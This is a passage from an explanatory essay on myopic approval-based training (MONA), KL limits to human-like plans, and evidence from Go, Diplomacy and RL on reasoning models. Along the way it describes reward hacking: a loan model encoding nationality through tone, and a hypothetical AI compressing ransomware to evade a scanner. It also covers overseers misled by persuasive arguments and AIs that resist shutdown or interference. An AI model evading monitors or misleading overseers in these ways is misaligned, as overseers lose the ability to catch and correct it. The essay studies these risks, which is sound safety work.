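The proof assumes accurate scores and applies only to measured reward, so it does not guarantee that the resulting policy has any true value. If the scores reflect the best possible policy instead of an expert's, MONA finds that policy. But an overseer who could give such scores would already know how good every surprising move is. Farquhar and colleagues concede that a move like AlphaGo's Move 37 would be difficult, if not impossible, for MONA to find.

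There is still a lot of room between the expert's level and the best possible policy. Farquhar and colleagues note that an AI can work at a speed and scale that people cannot match, which may make new strategies possible. It may also come up with a new strategy and explain to the overseer why it would work. Such explanations allow the overseer to approve more plans, but they also allow the AI to win approval with an argument that is persuasive but wrong.

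The experiments offer some support. In the loan task, the AI and its monitor began as the same model. The AI's true score rose during training, so it ended up doing better than that original model. The AI also received a reward for each correct decision, so approval alone did not produce the improvement.

Despite this optimism, Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for current systems. They expect it to reduce measured reward almost by definition, and they think developers can still catch and fix most reward hacking. They make an exception for developers who cannot tolerate even a low rate of disguised failures and do not trust the monitor to find them all.

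One example is an AI that learns to make money by sending emails containing ransomware. A scanner would probably catch the malicious code. If the developer penalized the AI in ordinary training whenever the scanner raised an alarm, the AI might learn to compress the code so that the scanner missed it. Under MONA, compression would earn approval only if the overseer thought it made the plan better.

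### The dispute over competitiveness

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, questioned this kind of training in a 2020 critique that Farquhar and colleagues cite. Rohin Shah replied at length, years before the MONA experiments. They agreed that training an AI one step at a time would not necessarily stop it from thinking ahead. If approval depends on long-term effects, an AI that can work out those effects will be better at earning approval. They disagreed about how much capability the method gives up and whether it makes the AI any safer.

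Ngo's main objection was that the overseer has to do too much of the work. In ordinary training, a developer only needs to recognise a good result, and the AI works out which actions led to it. An overseer who approves individual actions must instead predict how each one will help. AlphaGo could learn from a simple program that reported who had won. Ngo argued that the project would have taken years or decades longer if its developers had first needed to understand the merits of each move.

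Shah answered that someone always has to predict long-term effects, since nobody can wait a hundred years to score one action. He thought it risky to leave those predictions to an AI that may not choose what people consider good. Either people make the predictions, perhaps with the AI's help, or they need another reason to trust the AI, and Shah knew of no good one. Ngo agreed that plans lasting years or decades require prediction under any method, so his objection applies most strongly to tasks whose results arrive within minutes or months.

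Writing an email is an example of this middle range. Under ordinary training, an overseer who cannot tell whether an email is good can wait for the reply before rewarding the AI, but under approval-based training the overseer has to judge the draft without seeing the reply. Shah suggested letting the whole episode finish and then approving or disapproving each action separately.

Ngo thought this would restore the problem that approval was meant to solve. If a series of actions misleads the overseer about the final result, the overseer will look back and approve all of them. A version of this problem later appeared in the loan experiment with the frozen decision-maker, and MONA forbids using observed outcomes for that reason. Approval-based training therefore cannot recover this part of its lost capability without giving up some of its protection.

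Ngo also pointed out that approval and reward are mathematically interchangeable. Let M(s, a) be the approval for action a in situation s, and let s′ be the next situation. A developer could define the reward

R = M(s, a) − γ · max M(s′, a′)

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available next. An AI that plans ahead adds the discounted value of its best next action, which is γ · max M(s′, a′), and this cancels the subtracted term. It is left with M(s, a), so it ranks actions exactly as the overseer did. Ngo concluded that any good behaviour obtainable from approval is also obtainable from an ordinary reward.

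Shah accepted the equation but saw no reason to use it, because approval already shows the AI which actions were good, and the AI would have to work this out again from the converted reward. He also thought the two differ when the overseer makes mistakes. A small error in a reward can make a catastrophic plan worthwhile, because an AI that plans ahead will take many steps to reach the point where the error raises its reward. A small error in approval is much less likely to encourage a catastrophe. He gave the example of an AI that learned to drive a racing boat in circles because its reward happened to favour this. A person approving each action would not have approved the circling.

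Ngo replied that approval-based training works when people already know what good behaviour looks like. An AI that finds new strategies is valuable because people do not know which actions are best. To score those actions, an overseer would have to predict and judge their results, which amounts to calculating a reward by hand without observing what happens.

He doubted that the overseer would escape manipulation this way. Suppose an AI writes a novel one paragraph at a time, and has planned a book containing propaganda for AI. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer must predict the rest of the book in some detail, and the predicted propaganda may be persuasive too. Less detailed predictions would protect the overseer but be too vague to train a capable AI. For example, an overseer helping an AI design a rocket may need to know months ahead why a particular bolt matters.

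By the end, the disagreement had narrowed to how people judge actions. Shah thought that people mostly rely on learned habits and rules of thumb, and predict consequences only when something is new. Ngo thought that people naturally think in terms of outcomes, and that an overseer of a competitive AI would have little choice but to do so.

Shah conceded that if the AI is more intelligent than its overseer, the overseer would probably have to focus on consequences, and approval-based training might have little advantage over ordinary training. He hoped to keep the overseer more intelligent than the AI. In debate, for example, two AIs argue in front of a human judge, so each AI's overseer is the judge together with the other AI. In iterated amplification, an overseer uses AI assistance to break a hard judgement into easier ones. This assisted overseer would be slow, and the AI would learn to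 do quickly what the overseer could do only with time and help. Such an AI could be more capable than any unaided person without exceeding its overseer.

Ngo also assumed an overseer more intelligent than the AI, and still expected approval-based training to give up a lot of capability. He said the answer would depend on how amplification works in practice. The MONA experiments do not settle this, because an overseer could easily tell good steps from bad ones in those tasks.

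### Supervising the process

In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of the research organisation Ought argued more broadly for building AI systems from reasoning steps that people can understand and check, instead of training them end to end on results. They thought this could make AI more useful as well as safer, especially for long-range forecasts and policy questions, where good data on outcomes are scarce.

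An AI still has an incentive to use multi-step tricks if its earlier steps are credited with later rewards, even when every step is checked. The ordinary AIs in the coding and loan experiments received a score for every step, and learned to satisfy the overseer while preparing a trick for later. Farquhar and colleagues therefore distinguish MONA from most work on process supervision, which adds scores for individual steps but still trains the AI to maximize reward over many steps.

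In 2023, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, wrote a somewhat sceptical account of a stricter version that removes outcome rewards entirely. He later asked in the comments on Farquhar and colleagues' post whether MONA was the same idea, and one of its authors agreed that it was. That author thought the paper's contribution was to state the idea rigorously, show where the safety benefit comes from and test it.

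### The cost of readable reasoning

An overseer who approves reasoning has to be able to follow it. DeepSeek found that its reasoning model R1 tended to mix languages in its reasoning, so DeepSeek added a reward for staying in one language. This made the reasoning easier to read but slightly reduced performance.

*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (OpenAI, 2024) studies how training affects people's ability to check a model's solutions to school math problems. Training a model only to get the right answer made its solutions harder for people to check. Also rewarding it for solutions that a smaller model could verify kept them easier to check, but the model got fewer answers right than one trained for correctness alone. The paper calls this loss of accuracy a legibility tax.

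Both results measure how much accuracy a model loses when it has to express its reasoning clearly. School mathematics contains no methods beyond human understanding, and a chain of thought in two languages may describe a familiar argument. As with the KL experiments, the lost accuracy does not show how many unfamiliar strategies the model gave up.

Readable text can also hide the real reason for a decision. In one run of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so the AI received a higher reward for mentioning nationality. The ordinary version still left nationality out and signalled it through tone. The researchers suspect that the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training began. A developer could therefore give up some capability for clear reasoning and still not learn what the AI was relying on.

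In the discussion of Farquhar and colleagues' post, a contributor to the MONA project suggested how approval might work for long chains of reasoning. Human raters, helped by AIs that debate each step, would mark down any leap they could not follow, even a correct one, and prefer a longer series of steps that reached the same conclusion. The AI would need extra computation to take the longer route, and it would have to give up any conclusion it could not reach by steps the raters understood.

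## What do games show about strength away from human play?

Board games let researchers measure how well a plan worked, from the result of the game, and how likely people were to choose it, from archives of human games. Both are hard to measure elsewhere. In Go, the strongest programs sometimes win with moves that people would almost never play. In games that depend on cooperation, some programs that ignored human habits have done badly.

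### Move 37

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more territory than the other. On 10 March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the second of five games against Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional with 18 world titles. AlphaGo, playing black, placed its 19th stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally next to one of Lee's stones on the fourth line. Players call this a shoulder hit. They rarely played one so far from the edge, because it lets the opponent secure a lot of territory along the edge.

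After the match, Google put the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000, so a policy that always played it would diverge from human play by 9.2 nats in that position. AlphaGo had first learned from human games, then played against itself many thousands of times.

The professional commentators at first thought the move was a mistake. Fan Hui, a European champion who had lost 5–0 to AlphaGo five months earlier and then advised its developers, was also puzzled, but after about ten seconds he saw how the stone worked with the black stones already on the board. Hassabis recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026) that about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win. Lee admitted a clear loss and, according to the American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo Scores Another Win to Go Up 2-0 Against Lee Sedol* (2016), never felt he was ahead.

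Hassabis's claim that the 37th move was decisive is hard to test, because nobody can replay the game against Lee with a different move. Hassabis also co-founded DeepMind, so he is not an independent source. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) offers some independent support. In its analysis of the position, KataGo, a later Go program, would have played the same move after first making one exchange of stones.

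Farquhar and colleagues use Move 37 as an example of what MONA would probably miss. Fan Hui's reaction complicates this, because it suggests that an overseer who had spent months with AlphaGo could quickly see some sense in the move, even when other experts could not. But seeing how a move fits a position is easier than judging in advance that it is better than every alternative, and approval-based training would favour the move only if the overseer made that judgement.

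People can also find very unlikely moves. Lee won the fourth game with the help of his move 78, which Google gave the same 1-in-10,000 chance as Move 37. A KL limit tight enough to rule out Move 37 would also rule out one of the best moves a human played in the match.

### Learning Go without human games

In October 2017, Google DeepMind (2017) announced AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games. It started with random moves and improved only by playing against itself. It beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated Lee Sedol, 100 games to 0.

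That result does not isolate the effect of human games, because the two programs differed in other ways. AlphaGo Lee used separate neural networks to choose moves and to judge positions, while AlphaGo Zero used one network for both. AlphaGo Zero also used a simpler search and took only the stones on the board as input. Scientific American reported that AlphaGo Zero used four of Google's specialised chips, compared with 48 for AlphaGo Lee.

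AlphaGo Master, an intermediate version that also began with human games, is a better comparison. Google DeepMind's chart puts AlphaGo Lee at about 3,500 Elo points and Master at about 4,750. A 400-point lead means about ten wins for every loss, so with a lead of about 1,250 points, Master would lose to AlphaGo Lee only about once in 1,300 games. It would probably have won 100–0 as well.

AlphaGo Zero beat Master by 89 games to 11, a lead of about 360 Elo points. Master, whose training started from human games, therefore already had more than three quarters of AlphaGo Zero's advantage over AlphaGo Lee.

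Neither match shows what a program loses when it has to stay close to human play. AlphaGo Lee and Master first learned from people, but their developers did not penalise them for later playing differently.

### Search held near human play

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) tested such a restriction directly in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*. They started with neural networks that imitate people and added a search through possible future moves. For chess they used three existing networks called Maia, each trained on about 10 million online games between players at one level (rated around 1100, 1500 or 1900). For Go they trained a network on about 73,000 professional games.

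Their method, Monte Carlo tree search, explores one line of play at a time. At each position it follows the move with the highest value of

Q + c · τ · √N / (n + 1)

Q is the move's average result so far, τ is the probability that the imitation network gives the move, n is the number of times the search has tried it, and N is the total number of tries across all moves. The number c controls the pull toward human play. A large c keeps most of the search on moves that people like, while a small c means that small differences in expected results can decide the move. Earlier mathematical work showed that this procedure approximately maximises the expected result minus a KL penalty, so c has much the same effect as β in the formula for language models.

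The table shows how often each program's first choice matched the move a person played. The search explored 50 lines of play per move, and the standard errors are about 0.1 points or less.

| Players predicted | Imitation only (%) | c = 10 | c = 5 | c = 2 | c = 1 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated 1100 | 51.1 | 51.2 | 51.3 | 50.8 | 49.5 | 47.4 |
| Chess, rated 1500 | 52.4 | 52.7 | 52.9 | 52.8 | 51.9 | 50.1 |
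| Chess, rated 1900 | 53.2 | 53.6 | 54.0 | 54.3 | 53.8 | 52.4 |
| Go professionals | 57.8 | 58.1 | 58.3 | 58.5 | 58.1 | 57.1 |

The programs predicted human moves better when given a moderate amount of freedom, but worse when given too much. Jacob and colleagues also had the 1900-level chess program or the Go program play 1,000 games at each setting against its own imitation network. Most settings improved both prediction and strength. At some settings, a program won more than 90% of its games while still predicting human moves better than imitation alone. A 90% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 380 Elo points.

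The first steps away from pure imitation, which add some search, make the network both stronger and more like the people it imitates. On its own, the network chooses a move without looking ahead, whereas strong players plan. As a result, the network that imitates 1900-rated players plays hundreds of Elo points below them, except in very fast games, where people have little time to plan.

The differences between levels fit this explanation. Search improved prediction by only 0.2 points for players rated 1100, but by 1.1 points for those rated 1900, who probably plan more deeply. The weakest network also seems to play better than the people it learned from, because averaging over many players removes their individual mistakes. Planning therefore does less to help it match them.

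When a developer uses an imitation of people as the reference policy, a very tight KL limit can therefore exclude good plans that people would choose. Some of the lost capability comes from the imitation's weakness, and a better model of people would recover that part without making the AI less human-like.

The experiments covered only small departures from human play. If a win counts as 1 and c is 2, the second term of the formula gives an untried move with a human probability of 1 in 10,000 a bonus of only about 0.0014 in a search of 50 lines, so the search would almost never try it. After a million lines the bonus would be 0.2, which could be enough for the search to try the move. A setting of c that keeps a short search close to human play may therefore allow a move like Move 37 in a long one. Jacob and colleagues did not test their programs against people, and their results do not show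 how strong a program can become before it has to depart from human play.

Prediction accuracy also measures something different from KL divergence. If the Go network's confidence matches its accuracy, the move it ranks first has an average probability of about 58%. A program that always played that move would diverge from the network by an average of at least 0.55 nats per move, or 55 nats over 100 moves. This is about six times the divergence from Move 37, because many ordinary choices can add up to more than one strange one, as with the 20-step plan in the second section.

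### Diplomacy and the value of predicting people

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. They write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. A player can order a unit to support someone else's attack, and winning almost always requires some cooperation. In the no-press version, players cannot send messages, so they have to signal their intentions through their moves.

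DORA, a program from Meta, learned Diplomacy by playing against itself without human data. It became superhuman at a two-player version of the game. In the full seven-player game, it did well against copies of itself and poorly against other players.

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) explains the difference. In a balanced two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, some strategy does not lose on average whatever the opponent does, and self-play can find it with enough computation. Cooperation lacks this guarantee because there are many possible conventions and people use only a few of them. For example, two programs that learned to cooperate through an open communication channel would almost certainly not end up speaking English.

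Jacob and colleagues had already developed a way to use human conventions in Diplomacy. Their algorithm, piKL, searches for a set of strategies in which each player maximises expected score minus a penalty for departing from a policy that imitates human play. The penalty is the KL divergence from that policy multiplied by a coefficient, λ. With λ = 0.1, their program predicted human orders about as well as the imitation policy did, but scored 1.4 times as much as that policy when playing against copies of it. With λ = 0.001, the program scored about 5% higher and predicted human orders about 6% better than search without a penalty.

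The gain in strength was less certain against a mixture of programs, where the program with λ = 0.001 averaged 32.9% of the available score and a program using a different search method with no penalty averaged 31.3%. The difference is about 1.6 standard errors.

Bakhtin and colleagues then built the penalty into self-play training to produce Diplodocus. They entered two versions of it, along with DORA and BRBot, in a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants. BRBot was trained to do as well as possible against a fixed model that imitates people. Each game had seven anonymous players, one program and six people, so an equal share of the score would be 14.3%. The ranks below cover the 43 participants who played at least five games.

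| Program | Use of human play in training | Rank | Elo | Average score (± standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Stronger KL penalties | 1 | 181 | 27% ± 4% |
| Diplodocus-Low | A wider range of penalties, including a very weak one | 3 | 152 | 26% ± 4% |
| BRBot | A fixed imitation as its opponents | 6 | 119 | 23% ± 4% |
| DORA | None | 32 | −20 | 13% ± 3% |

Diplodocus-High's lead over DORA is nearly three standard errors, but its lead over BRBot is less than one. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that the tournament does not prove that Diplodocus is better than the best human players. Three experts reviewed the games without knowing which program was which. Each chose one of the Diplodocus versions as the strongest and one as the program they would most like to cooperate with.

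Bakhtin and colleagues trained another program that began by imitating people and then learned through self-play, with no penalty for departing from human play. It became worse at predicting human moves as training continued. Diplodocus-High kept most of its accuracy at predicting human moves and scored much higher against human-like opponents, even when both programs used the same search method.

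The penalty had less effect on Diplodocus's own moves. Its planning modeled players with values of λ from 0.0001 to 0.1, but after the first turn it chose its own moves with λ = 0.0001. If the whole score of a game counts as 1, the penalty for a 1-in-10,000 action is 0.92 at λ = 0.1 but only about 0.0009 at λ = 0.0001. Diplodocus therefore modeled many players as sticking closely to human habits, but could depart from those habits itself for a tiny gain. It still considered only up to 30 likely actions per player at each turn, drawn from a network trained with the penalty.

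In a two-player contest with exact rules, staying close to human play cannot raise the best achievable strength and may lower it, although it may help a program learn. When success depends on other people, staying close to human play can add strength, because a program has to anticipate what people will do and act in ways they can work with. But an AI can predict people well without restricting its own plans much. The success of Diplodocus is better evidence for training an AI on human behaviour than for tightly limiting what it may do.

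### People learn from the programs

The set of familiar plans also changes as people study what machines do. In Google Arts & Culture's *The story of AlphaGo*, Fan Hui says AlphaGo freed human players from tradition. Lee's *8 years later* (2024) describes players around the world using AlphaGo to look for new moves and strategies. These are players' impressions, but a match in July 2026 is a more concrete example.

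Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo with a two-stone handicap, worth about 18 points at the start. He lost the first game, then won the second by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5. Nate Morse, an American Go teacher, told Lantz in an interview in *go lives* that Shin had opened the second game with a long and very complicated corner sequence. KataGo's search treated the position as one in which a human would struggle, but Shin had memorised the correct replies by studying KataGo beforehand. Morse estimates that professionals lose about 90% of casual games with the same handicap against FineArt, another strong program.

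The conditions favoured Shin. According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, he had five hours per game plus 30 seconds a move, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not compute during his turns. Morse adds that the organisers had turned down some of the features that help KataGo play handicap games. The three games show that an expert can learn a machine's answers well enough to use them against it, but not how much of Shin's success came from studying AI.

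A reference policy can therefore go out of date. Jacob and colleagues trained their Go network on professional games only up to 2014, before AlphaGo. Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 1 in 10,000, but players have since learned the move and now choose it 1 time in 20. If the developer retrained the network on recent games, the KL divergence of a policy that always plays the move would fall from 9.2 nats to 3.0. The AI would gain capability at the same KL limit, without the developer having to accept moves that current players find strange.

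People do not learn everything that makes the programs strong. Morse thinks Shin calculated sequences better than KataGo did in this match. But Shin had trouble judging the positions at the end of those sequences, when two very different outcomes might leave him ahead by seven points or by nine. An overseer in approval-based training could likewise understand every step of two plans but be unable to tell which is better.

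The newspaper report also describes how players have learned to respond when an AI starts a fight or leaves a weak group of stones undefended. They usually assume that it has a good reply ready, relying on the program's record without seeing why the move works. If an overseer approved plans on that basis, more unfamiliar plans would pass, but approval would protect much less against plans that were bad for reasons the overseer could not see.

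### What exact rules leave out

Games make the benefit of unfamiliar plans unusually easy to confirm. The rules of Go determine who has won, so a move that leads to a win achieves exactly what the player wanted. In the earlier clinic example, by contrast, an unfamiliar plan with a high score could be a real improvement or a trick.

Even in Go, a program's judgement of an unfinished game can be wrong. Morse describes KataGo users who look for complicated positions that the program misreads, so that its developers can train it on them. These users can settle a disagreement about a position by exploring it further, because every line of play eventually leads to a definite result. But a company that adopts an unusual ten-year strategy cannot go back and try the alternatives.

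Another advantage of games is that programs can easily repeat them. AlphaGo Zero could play against itself from the opening position as often as its developers' computers allowed, and its failed experiments hurt no one. In Diplomacy, the rules give an exact score, but a program cannot learn from self-play how people will respond. Much open-ended work lacks a reliable score and also involves unpredictable people, so the strength that Go programs gain by departing from human play may not carry over to it.

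Games could also understate what people have missed. A Go player chooses among at most 361 points on a board that people have studied for about 3,000 years, while a scientist can change the question or invent a new instrument. AlphaGo found a new strategy within Go, but Hassabis thinks true invention would mean creating a game as deep and elegant as Go. Results from existing games can't show how often a restriction to familiar plans would exclude such an invention.

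## Do the most valuable plans lie near human practice?

Outside games, how much an AI loses by keeping to human-familiar plans depends on how many of the valuable plans resemble what people already do. If most of them do, the AI loses little by giving up the rest. Supporters and critics of the view that most do have argued mainly from general principles, but studies of reasoning models and the mathematical results of 2026 now provide some evidence.

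### The argument that little is lost

The argument has three premises:

1. Most of AI's economic and research value comes from doing known kinds of work faster, more cheaply and more reliably.
2. New results mostly recombine known methods.
3. Plans have to work among people and institutions, which limits how strange a useful plan can be.

If all three are true, an AI restricted to human-familiar plans keeps most of its value.

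The first premise fits much of what companies buy. A firm that automates its invoices wants the invoices it already sends, with fewer mistakes. A warehouse robot that damages more goods than it moves is worthless, however inventive its movements. A language model trained only to predict text can produce almost anything, but few customers have a use for it. Training on instructions and human feedback narrows that range, and customers prefer the narrower model, as OpenAI found with InstructGPT.

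Some abilities also have no buyers. Many accounts of AI catastrophe involve a system that plans over millions or billions of years and treats people as an obstacle. No customer today would pay much more for such a system than for one that looks ahead a few months or years, so a developer would lose almost no revenue by giving up the extra planning.

Carlsmith gives a related reason in an essay on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They argue that current training methods will give AIs strange motives, and that a superintelligent AI acting on them would be catastrophic. Carlsmith accepts that extreme optimisation for slightly wrong long-term goals would leave a future with almost nothing people value. But he denies that developers need AIs with "long-term consequentialist motivations we're happy to see optimized extremely hard". (A consequentialist AI chooses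 actions for their results.) He thinks an AI that follows instructions and refuses to seize power could still do a great deal of valuable work, including research on making the next generation of AIs safe.

Carlsmith's restriction is weaker than requiring human-familiar plans. He wants AIs to reject a particular class of actions, such as resisting shutdown or taking over, but does not ask that everything else they do look familiar. Such an AI could still use the clinic's strange booking order, or prove a theorem by a method nobody had seen. Carlsmith acknowledges that an AI might look for the nearest harmful plan that its prohibitions fail to cover. He also thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on strange motives to restrain an AI smarter than people. Requiring familiar plans would rule out more of the harmful plans that the prohibitions miss, but also more good plans.

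### The argument that the best plans are elsewhere

Critics reply that people can already do known kinds of work, so the special value of a superhuman AI lies in what people would not think of. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI saves a drug company $100 million a year on paperwork and also has a 1% chance each year of finding a treatment worth $20 billion that no chemist would have considered. That chance adds $200 million a year in expected value. Restricting the AI to familiar plans would make no difference in about 99 years out of 100, but the company would lose two thirds of the AI's expected value.

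The second premise can be true without supporting the conclusion. A field with 1,000 known methods has about 166 million combinations of three. If only one combination solves a problem, a researcher who picks three methods at random has a one in 166 million chance of finding it. An AI that always chose it would diverge from that researcher by 18.9 nats, twice as much as for Move 37. Real researchers choose far better than at random, but a plan made entirely of familiar parts can still be one that people would almost never produce.

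The third premise is strongest for plans that depend on other people's cooperation. But an AI can predict people well without restricting its own plans much, as results in Diplomacy showed. And some work, such as designing a circuit or proving a theorem, involves few people until the result is ready.

Yudkowsky's argument concerns survival more than profit. He holds that once several groups can build very powerful AI, someone will have to perform a "pivotal act", an action large enough to stop the others from building one that destroys the world. He doubts that an AI weak enough to be safe by default could do this. If a modest plan were enough, people could already carry it out, and he thinks nobody has found one. He also doubts that people could check a plan powerful enough to work, because they could not foresee all its consequences. If he is right, some of the most important plans lie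 far from human practice, since people have not found them and could not check them.

Carlsmith hopes instead that a large amount of safe AI labour, much of it spent on safety research, would leave people in a much better position. The two disagree partly about whether enough ordinary work, done quickly, can achieve what no group of people could alone.

Although nobody needs an AI that plans for a billion years, developers have a reason to keep extending how far ahead their AIs can plan, because better planning is worth money at every length from minutes to years. Shorter plans can also be dangerous. An AI with a three-month project could still gain by stopping people from interfering during that time.

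### What repeated attempts reveal

Reasoning models offer a test of the second premise. Reinforcement learning may teach a model new methods or only make it use its existing ones more reliably. If it mostly does the latter, the rewarded plans were already near the reference policy.

Researchers compare the two explanations with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of at least one success is

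pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

In this invented example, a test has two problems. Before training, the model solves the first problem in half of its attempts and the second in 1 of 100. Training makes it nearly perfect on the first but removes the method it needed for the second.

| | Problem 1, one attempt | Problem 2, one attempt | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 1% | 25.5% | 96.2% |
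| After training | 95% | 0% | 47.5% | 50% |

The trained model is much better for a user who wants one answer, but it can solve fewer problems. Pass@k can also be used to bound how far a policy must diverge from a model to solve a problem reliably. If the model solves a problem at least once in 256 attempts on average, a policy could solve it every time while diverging from the model by at most about 5.5 nats.

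*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after training with verifiable rewards on problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with a single attempt at each problem, but the original models caught up and then overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts at each problem.

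Some of those successes could have been lucky guesses, since the test checks only the final answer. Yue and colleagues therefore read the working for the hardest school mathematics problems that each model had solved. The original model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the programming results, because a program has to pass a set of tests.

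One study concluded that current reinforcement learning does not produce fundamentally new ways of reasoning. It also found that a model could learn new ones by imitating a stronger model's solutions.

However, pass@k does not set an absolute limit on what a model can solve. Yue and colleagues point out that even random typing would produce a correct solution given an astronomical number of attempts. The measure is informative only because the original models succeeded within a number of attempts that researchers can feasibly run.

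### Gains and losses, question by question

An average score can hide which problems a model learned to solve and which it stopped solving. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) compared results on each question before and after training, with up to 16,384 attempts on some questions. One of their main cases was ProRL, a method for unusually long reinforcement learning, which they tested on 3,404 questions.

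| Result for the second version of ProRL | Mathematics | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Both models solved it | 1,349 | 1,039 |
| Only the trained model solved it | 9 | 39 |
| Only the original model solved it | 62 | 113 |
| Neither solved it | 127 | 666 |

The trained model gained 48 questions and lost 175. All the other models Wu and colleagues compared this way also lost more questions than they gained, although the larger ones lost very few. A weaker starting model, OLMo-2 with 1 billion parameters, gained 83 and lost 104.

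Training was still very useful. On a hard graph-colouring task, where a model must colour connected points differently, accuracy on one attempt rose from 12% to 96%. With 2,048 attempts, the original and trained models both solved every puzzle. If the original model had solved each puzzle 12% of the time, a policy could have reached 96% with a KL divergence of only 1.9 nats, which a moderate KL limit would allow.

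On other tasks, the trained model did better with one attempt, but the original model overtook it as the number of attempts grew. On puzzles about counting animals' legs, the trained model solved 28% with one attempt, compared with 4% for the original model. With 1,024 attempts, the original model solved 40% and the trained model 30%.

ProRL's KL penalty may not explain why the model stayed within its original reach, because *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports similar losses without a penalty. Reinforcement learning strengthens answers that the model produces, so it seldom rewards a very rare one. Training in that paper made eight attempts at each problem and went through the problems 20 times, for a total of 160 attempts per problem. If the model used a method once in 10,000 attempts, the method would have less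 than a 2% chance of appearing in those 160.

An ordinary training run may therefore stay close to its starting point even when nobody requires it to. In that case, a loose restriction takes away little capability, because the AI would not have found the excluded plans anyway. The loss could grow if developers found better ways to explore.

### Some problems do come within reach

Chen and colleagues also found evidence that training can enable a model to solve new problems. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and tracked the problems it had failed 256 times before training. After training, the model could solve a "non-trivial fraction" of these, but it failed a larger number that it had previously solved, so the total number solved fell.

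A model that fails a problem 256 times may still be able to solve it. If it solves the problem once in 256 attempts on average, it has a 37% chance of failing all 256. Some of the apparent gains could therefore be due to luck.

A second experiment, in which Chen and colleagues trained the model only on problems where all eight of its current attempts had failed, is more persuasive. On difficult tests, pass@256 then rose above the original model's score. Ordinary training mostly uses problems that the model already solves at least occasionally. If the true success rate on a problem is one in eight, pass@256 is already almost 100%, so further practice cannot raise it and can only make the model favour some of its correct methods over others.

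They turned this into a training method that puts most of the weight on unsolved problems. The method raised pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 53.3% to 63.3%, while GRPO lowered it to 46.7%. The AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the gain is three problems. On three other tests, the method kept pass@256 level or raised it by less than half a point. Its accuracy on a single attempt, the result most users would notice, was somewhat lower than GRPO's.

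Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found larger gains on BoxNet, a planning task that their model could rarely solve before training. Training Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics raised its BoxNet accuracy from 3.8% to 9.9% on one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024 attempts. Across all their tests, though, training most often improved accuracy on one attempt and lowered it with 1,024, especially in mathematics. The effect also depended on the training problems, as adding 5,000 programming problems reversed the direction of the change on a set of programming contests.

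Cheng and colleagues also compared the strategies the two models used. They collected 16 answers from each model to each of 240 questions and had a language model sort the answers by strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 in the original model to 2.66 in the trained model. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy missing from the original model's 16 answers to the same question.

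One programming problem was to find places where one pattern of letters occurred close to another. All 16 of the original model's answers compared every pair of positions. After training, 11 of 16 answers used binary search, which finds an entry in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the list. Programmers learn binary search in their first courses, so a method can be new for a model on a given question and still be familiar to people. The original model may also have used binary search occasionally. If it did so 5% of the time, there would be a 44% chance of seeing no binary search in 16 answers.

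These studies support the second premise for the tasks they cover. Most gains came from choosing known methods more often, and even the new successes may have used textbook techniques. But for most of these questions, researchers already knew the answer or had a program that could compute it. Such tests contain few problems that lack a human-like solution, so they can't show how much capability a restricted AI would lose on such problems. The models were also small by the standards of 2026, and many of the training runs were short. Unsolved problems in mathematics are a harder test.

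### Results that people had missed

In October 2026, OpenAI announced an AI proof that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi had introduced the hypothesis in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of yes-or-no variables can satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of them. The hypothesis states that every method of solving 3-SAT with n variables takes time of at least 2^(cn) for some fixed c above zero. As Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's algorithm replaces cn with a constant multiple of

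n · log log n / √(log n)

This grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of n, so it refutes the hypothesis. Anthropic released its own refutation soon afterwards.

No human had found such an algorithm in 27 years, but people could follow the proof quickly. Within days, the computer scientists Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted versions in which they aimed for simplicity rather than the fastest possible algorithm. A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published an 18-page proof that they describe as "elementary and self-contained". Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, quotes their statement that the main ideas were their own but that they had used ChatGPT extensively to learn about the problem and explore possible approaches.

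These later proofs suggest that the refutation did not need methods far beyond existing theory. They do not show that OpenAI's system reached it by familiar steps, because people often find a simpler route once they know a result is true. Mazor and Pass also had help from an AI.

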